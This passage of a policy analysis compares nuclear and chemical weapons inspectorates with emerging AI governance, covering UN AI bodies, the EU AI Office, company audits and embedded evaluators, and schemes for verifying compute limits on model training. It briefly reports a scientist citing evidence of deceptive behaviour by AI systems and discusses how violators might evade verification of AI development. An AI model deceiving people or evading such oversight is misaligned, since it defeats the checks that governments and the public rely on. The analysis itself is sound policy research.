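If the obstacle is the owners' unwillingness, an inspectorate might have nothing to inspect. The Trilateral Initiative is the best evidence for that view, since neither government submitted any plutonium even though an agency was willing to inspect it and a model agreement existed.

The chemical case also suggests that governments lose little by waiting. A preparatory commission in The Hague recruited and trained inspectors between the convention's signature in 1993 and its entry into force in 1997, and they began work within about two months of that date. Those four years were short compared with the 26 it then took to destroy the stocks. An inspectorate that started much earlier would have to guess what a future treaty would require, and the guess could be far wrong, as Mayhew and colleagues' point about 4,000 warheads and 100 shows.

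Supporters of creating a body in advance reply that political openings can be sudden and brief. Their strongest example is Syria, which agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat of air strikes. The convention's ten-year deadline for destroying weapons had already passed, so under Article IV the OPCW's Executive Council set the schedule. Inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October, 17 days after Syria filed its accession papers, and by the following June ships had removed about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. If governments had needed to create an inspectorate first, the opportunity would probably have passed. Syria has been accused of keeping a secret stock, so the removal may have been incomplete, but it took the declared chemicals away from an army fighting a civil war.

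South Africa's disarmament is a less dramatic example of the same point. IAEA inspectors arrived two months after the country's safeguards agreement took effect, while most of the plant records and the people who had kept them were still there.

The other good reason for not waiting is to preserve skills. Mayhew and colleagues warn of a widening gap between the generation that negotiated the old treaties and the officials who would have to negotiate new ones. They recommend simulations, joint work between weapons laboratories and proper funding for the UN's new expert group. An inspector who was 45 at the last New START visit, in March 2020, will be 60 in 2035. Training exercises can pass on some of what that person knows, but probably not how to handle a dispute with a base commander over the size of a warhead cover.

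Less evidence supports the claim that having a body ready would remove an excuse for not disarming. Governments do use verification as an argument, as NATO did when it criticised the ban treaty. Mayhew and colleagues note that some governments now say they can't negotiate because they don't trust each other, and answer that states verify because they lack trust. That is a good reply, but no nuclear-armed state has disarmed because an inspector was available. The Trilateral Initiative, the closest thing to a test, removed the technical excuse but didn't change the decision.

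The monitoring network for the nuclear test ban falls between the two positions. It has run for years although its treaty is not in force, and it detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. But its staff still can't inspect a suspicious site, because thirty years after governments finished the treaty, some of the states that must ratify it haven't. Governments also set up the network after agreeing on a text that specified what it should detect and where its stations should be.

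In the other successful cases, the OPCW was likewise ready for Syria and the IAEA for South Africa because each already had a treaty to apply and other members to inspect. This evidence supports preparing an inspector for states that join an existing treaty late, so it applies most directly to the ban treaty. Its members have already agreed on a deadline for eliminating every warhead, and the treaty lacks only a member with warheads. The evidence gives much less support to building an inspectorate for Article VI, because governments have yet to agree on what inspectors should count under it.

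Even for the ban treaty, a large new agency would be hard to justify while no nuclear-armed state wants to join. A small unit inside the IAEA would have other work to do in the meantime, and much of its knowledge would still be useful after disarmament. In *Layered Verification*, Herzog (2025) argues that a world without nuclear weapons would have to watch advanced civilian nuclear programmes closely, with several overlapping kinds of inspection, because they would offer the quickest way back to a bomb. He expects this to take a great deal of money and political will, but the IAEA's daily work is already the closest thing to it.

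## AI governance functions that no body is assigned

People who want international rules for artificial intelligence (AI) often look to nuclear institutions, usually the IAEA, as an example. They worry most about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which a few companies, mostly American and Chinese, train in large data centres. Such a model might help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, or might act in ways its developers cannot control. Because a model trained in one country can do harm in another, governments may one day want promises from each other about how they build and use AI, and some way to check that they are kept.

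As of late 2026, the United Nations has a scientific panel on AI and an annual conference, and the European Union has a regulator with legal powers over AI companies. But no body has the right to carry out inspections to check whether a state is keeping a promise about AI that it made to another state.

### Two lists of functions

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) contains the first detailed list of AI governance functions. Four of the eight concern science and technology: supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and widening access to it. The other four concern rules: setting safety standards, helping others apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips.

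The researchers found international efforts under way for only three of the eight functions. Several organisations were working on consensus, standards bodies had begun developing standards, and the United States, Japan and the Netherlands were restricting exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Nobody was monitoring compliance. Ho and colleagues suggested that a new organisation could set standards and possibly monitor compliance. They expected this to be very hard "across major geopolitical divides", though they thought the major powers might share an interest in safe AI.

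The second list is in the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The UN secretary-general had asked this group of experts to consider, among other things, whether the world needed an AI agency. The group outlined six functions that one could have:

- setting safety standards
- monitoring AI systems that could threaten international peace or cause grave breaches of human rights
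- investigating reports of incidents and misuse
- verifying compliance with international obligations
- coordinating accountability, emergency responses and remedies after incidents
- promoting cooperation on peaceful uses

The experts described the agency but did not recommend it. They wrote that the case for a body with verification and enforcement powers "has not been made thus far", and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. They instead recommended seven lighter measures, including a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, both of which the General Assembly created in August 2025.

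### Who performs the functions in late 2026

| Function | Proposed by | Who performs it |
|---|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus on benefits and risks | Both | UN scientific panel |
| Holding policy discussions among all governments | UN High-level Advisory Body on AI | UN Global Dialogue |
| Supporting safety research | Ho and colleagues | Network of national AI institutes, in part |
| Developing frontier AI jointly | Ho and colleagues | Nobody; companies develop it separately |
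| Widening access to AI | Both | No single body; the UN Global Dialogue discusses it |
| Setting safety standards | Both | International standards bodies; the EU AI Office for the EU market |
| Helping others apply the standards | Ho and colleagues | EU AI Office, for the EU market |
| Controlling chips and other inputs | Ho and colleagues | Individual governments, through export controls |
| Investigating incidents | UN High-level Advisory Body on AI | EU AI Office, for the EU market; nobody worldwide |
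| Coordinating emergency responses | UN High-level Advisory Body on AI | Nobody |
| Monitoring AI that could threaten international peace | UN High-level Advisory Body on AI | Nobody |
| Verifying that states keep international commitments | Both | **Nobody** |

The two UN bodies have narrow mandates. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and publish one summary report a year. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can present evidence to governments but not tell them what to do. The Dialogue brings together governments, companies and others to discuss AI for up to two days a year, and its co-chairs then write a summary. Neither body may cover military AI, much as the IAEA's routine inspections do not cover nuclear weapons.

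The network of national AI institutes began in 2024. Its founders included the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, but not China. The institutes compare testing methods and run joint tests, but the network has no power over its members or AI companies.

The EU AI Office can demand documents from companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, evaluate the models, and, since August 2026, seek fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Because these powers also cover American and Chinese companies, the office is the closest thing frontier AI has to a foreign inspector. But it enforces EU law against companies, and that law does not cover AI built only for military or national security purposes. The American and Chinese governments have made no AI commitments that the office could verify.

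The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI comes closer in form, since its parties are states and must report on how they apply it. But it gives nobody a right to inspect, and it excludes national defence.

There is little sign that the UN bodies will gain stronger powers soon. Most of the world's governments sent delegations to the first Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) finds that their statements offered "very little" about a forum to keep AI from endangering peace or security. Access to the technology was the theme most likely to produce commitments. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists similar recurring themes, such as global AI divides, infrastructure and human rights. However, UN secretary-general António Guterres included safety and red lines among his four priorities, according to IISD,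 a sustainable development institute.

In January, the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed six outcomes for the first two Dialogues, beginning with a global framework for evaluating frontier AI. However, *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), from the same New York University centre, quotes the co-chairs' conclusion after the first meeting that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

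### Who checks the companies

Most existing checks on AI take place at American companies, with their consent. In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord on AI safety with the White House. In December they agreed on deadlines, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor "to monitor model safety". By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and each "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

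Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary. There is also no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could keep its December promise just by signing a contract.

The US government also examines some models itself. In June 2026 Donald Trump ordered the creation of a framework that lets officials spend up to a month before release vetting the most advanced systems for national security risks, Newsday reported. Developers don't have to take part. In September a coalition of advocacy groups complained in a letter published by ARI (2026) that the framework was confidential. Other governments therefore cannot learn what a model that passed was tested for.

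Evaluators working inside AI companies see more than those outside. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. He called this "the key step for verifiability" of any promise to slow down, and compared it to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

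Anthropic began the following month. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that six evaluators from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, now have such access, and that the company cannot veto their findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish all the evidence about its models, because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The company therefore shows the evidence to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. In November, OpenAI announced similar agreements with four outside groups, including METR.

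This arrangement resembles the information barriers in warhead inspections, with METR in place of the electronic device. METR sees the secret data and tells everyone else the result, so the public has to trust METR as inspectors had to trust the device.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&amp;D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This restriction closely parallels the ban on spreading warhead designs. METR was free to say that its conclusions depended on redacted evidence, and it did.

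SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and is too close to the people it assesses. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares office space with some of them. The more serious complaint is that METR lacks authority. The comparison with bank supervision fails because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, while a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. However, an evaluator with no legal powers can still embarrass a company by publishing its findings.

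Karpf (2026) asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that the company proposing to set the pace is currently ahead of its competitors.

| Arrangement | Who checks | Must the company accept it? | Who learns the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | EU AI Office | Yes, to offer models in the EU | The EU, and the public in part |
| US order of June 2026 | US government | No | US government |
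| White House accord | An auditor the company hires | No | Not settled in the published dates |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | METR | No | The public, after redactions |

Even if all these arrangements worked perfectly, they would not verify a promise between states. Suppose the United States and China each agreed not to train models above a certain size without notifying the other. China could learn something from an audit of OpenAI only if it trusted an auditor that OpenAI had chosen and paid, and even then it would learn nothing about a secret American military project. The United States would have even less information, since none of the six companies in the accord is Chinese.

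### Proposals for verifying an AI agreement

Researchers have thought a good deal about how inspectors could check such a promise, mostly starting from computing power. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, in buildings that draw as much electricity as a town and are, like missile silos, hard to hide.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a limit on training computation as a compromise. An ideal agreement might instead require international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe, but the field does not yet understand AI safety well enough to say what such a case should contain. Arms control negotiators made a similar choice when they limited missile launchers because they could not count warheads.

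Suppose, for illustration, that an agreement bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, and that one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so a run at the limit would take

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

or about 96 days on 30,000 chips. An inspector could then do for chips what the IAEA did for South Africa's uranium. A data centre with 50,000 chips has 4.5 million chip-days available in 90 days. If its logs account for 4.2 million, the other 300,000 were either idle or doing something undeclared. That is only about a tenth of a forbidden run, but ten such data centres would have enough unexplained capacity between them for a whole one.

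The limit would also need regular revision. Ho and colleagues noted in 2023 that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed standard was falling about tenfold every two years. If that continued and the whole decline came from better training methods, then after two years a developer could train the model that the limit was meant to prevent with a tenth of the computation. Nuclear inspectors don't have this problem because the amount of plutonium in a bomb hardly changes from one decade to the next.

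*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) sets out the most detailed verification scheme, with six layers so that a violator who evades one may still be caught by another.

- Security features built into the chips could certify what work each chip has done.
- Separate devices could tap the network between chips, or measure the electricity they use.
- Inspectors could interview staff, and whistleblowers could report violations.

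One technique for verifying AI training is to repeat part of the work. The owner of a data centre records a training run in segments, and inspectors choose some at random, run them again on a trusted computer and compare the results. If the owner has falsified 1 per cent of 10,000 segments, repeating 300 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false segment, using 3 per cent of the original computation. The arithmetic is the same as for plutonium containers under the Trilateral Initiative. AI inspectors have the advantage that a calculation, unlike a warhead's dismantlement, can be repeated, although small numerical differences between machines make exact repetition harder.

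Other difficulties would be familiar from the British-Norwegian exercises. Repeating a declared run shows that the declaration is correct, but not that it is complete, because it could leave out a secret data centre. Owners would want to keep their code and data from the inspectors. American companies also design most of the leading AI chips, so a Chinese official might doubt that a chip's built-in security features report only what the treaty allows.

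Much of this equipment still has to be built and tested, and the institution that would use it is even less developed. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) mentions hardware that would automatically alert "an international authority" to unauthorised code, but no such authority exists. The paper also suggests that a future body could give permanent seats or extra votes to the countries that lead in AI. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) leaves to later research what powers an international institution should have, how it should make decisions, and what it should do about violations. The 2025 study of verification mechanisms leaves enforcement aside and assumes that governments already have "substantial political will" to cooperate.

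These limits are sensible for a research project, but they leave AI verification at roughly the same stage as the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification. Both have a growing set of tools that nobody has the right to use on a real site.

### The warning, tested on AI

The nuclear cases suggest a pessimistic argument about AI:

1. Governments first create bodies for tasks that do not bind the strongest states.
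2. They leave checking the strongest states for later.
3. Later does not come.
4. Therefore no body will check whether the leading AI states keep their commitments.

Part of the comparison between nuclear and AI governance comes from the AI literature. Members of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI discuss the bargain behind the IAEA. Ho and colleagues cite the IAEA and the post-war plan for an atomic development authority as precedents, and *Governing dual-use technologies* draws lessons from a range of security agreements. The argument from the lack of a disarmament inspector to AI, including its three premises, is not in that literature and is an inference from the nuclear history.

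The first premise fits AI quite well. The UN has created an AI panel that may not prescribe policy and a conference with no power to make decisions, and it has excluded military systems from the scope of both. The United States has the leading companies, and the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) says that the US delegation spoke in February of "the rejection of global governance". China is more interested in new institutions, but Brookings reports that it wants to build an alternative structure for AI governance.

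But the order in which bodies appear is weaker evidence than it seems. A scientific panel costs little, and it makes sense to study a problem before regulating it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which inspired the AI panel, also came before the climate treaties. The EU AI Office is a partial exception too, because its rules bind the strongest companies, though not the strongest states.

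The NPT requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections, but no state has accepted international inspection of its AI. This is fairer than the NPT because it treats all states alike, but it leaves AI governance with nothing like the IAEA's decades of inspection experience to build on.

The UN's experts put the postponement in writing, which is unusually direct evidence for the second premise. They said governments might need an institution with monitoring, verification and enforcement powers if the risks became "more serious, and more concentrated". They suggested thresholds, including the prospect of uncontrollable AI systems and signs of superintelligence, which they did not see in the systems of 2024. In the same chapter, they warned that waiting for a threat to emerge could mean acting too late.

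The UN scientific panel has since described the same dilemma. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned in July that governments need scientific evidence to regulate AI well, but may lose the chance to act while they wait for it. Its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, cited growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems and said that science could not rule out catastrophic harm. Two months later, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer. These statements do not prove that the world has crossed one of the thresholds, but no body is responsible for determining when it has. The UN panel is badly placed to announce that it is time for a stronger agency, because it may not prescribe policy.

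The third premise is the weakest. It has held so far for nuclear and biological weapons, but clearly not for chemical weapons. States banned the use of poison gas in war in 1925 and signed a treaty with an inspectorate 68 years later, in 1993, once the main owners had largely decided to give the weapons up. Only two years have passed since the UN's experts advised waiting on AI. That is far too short a time to show that governments will never act, though it may be a long time for the technology. If AI reaches the thresholds within a few years, a delay that was tolerable for nerve gas would be too long for AI.

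The conclusion is therefore too strong. The cases support the narrower prediction that no international body will check the leading AI states until those states accept a limit on themselves. A dangerous incident could lead them to accept one quickly, as Syria did with its chemical weapons after the sarin attack near Damascus. More panels and conferences probably won't persuade them without such an incident.

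### Reasons not to create a body yet

Critics of an early AI inspectorate can point out that one founded in 2026 would have nothing to inspect, because no treaty limits how large a model a country may train or what it may use one for. The slowdown Amodei wants would start with companies, and the White House accord is between companies and their own government. The nuclear record supports this objection, since agreed limits came before inspectors in every successful case.

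The objection is less persuasive against preparing the tools. Baker and colleagues list problems that will take years of engineering to solve, so a government that wanted a treaty quickly could not verify one. The scientists who designed the seismic network for the nuclear test ban started work twenty years before the treaty.

A second group of critics thinks that the United States and China could check each other. *Governing dual-use technologies* calls them the world's two leading AI powers, and an agreement between two governments would be much easier to negotiate than one among 190. Mutual inspections under New START worked for a decade, but other countries had to take the results on trust. After the pandemic interrupted the inspections in 2020, a falling-out between the United States and Russia kept them from resuming. The UN's experts counted 118 countries that belonged to none of seven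 major AI initiatives outside the UN. Those countries would have as little say in a private arrangement between the United States and China as they had in nuclear arms control, though they too would suffer if a model did serious harm.

Some would avoid cooperation altogether. According to the 2025 study of verification mechanisms, international agreements may be unnecessary if the United States keeps its lead through chip export controls and very strong security around its models. This might protect Americans from Chinese AI for a while, but it would not reassure China or anyone else about American AI, and it depends on a lead that could disappear.

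The most practical worry is that naming a body early would lock in a bad design. The UN's experts stress that AI fits the IAEA's model poorly. Nuclear energy involves specific materials, and governments control much of the equipment, whereas AI is a loose term for many techniques, and private companies own the most powerful systems. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide, while AI weapons may be neither. An agency set up to count training operations could spend years defending a limit after better training methods had made it useless.

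Governments can assign a task without settling how to do it. The NPT gave the IAEA the job of inspection three years before the agency's members agreed on what the new inspections would involve. The 2017 ban treaty left too much open, since its parties have yet to designate an authority to verify disarmament. For AI, a small office with a mandate to prepare for verification would commit governments to very little. It could test equipment in volunteers' data centres and work out what a first inspection would require. The UN's experts suggested an even smaller step, in which the scientific panel would commission research on when a stronger agency would be needed.

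Governments will have chances to consider this in 2027. The second Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May, and its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must seek governments' agreement on "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. These will feed into a UN review in September, when the General Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue should continue in their present form.
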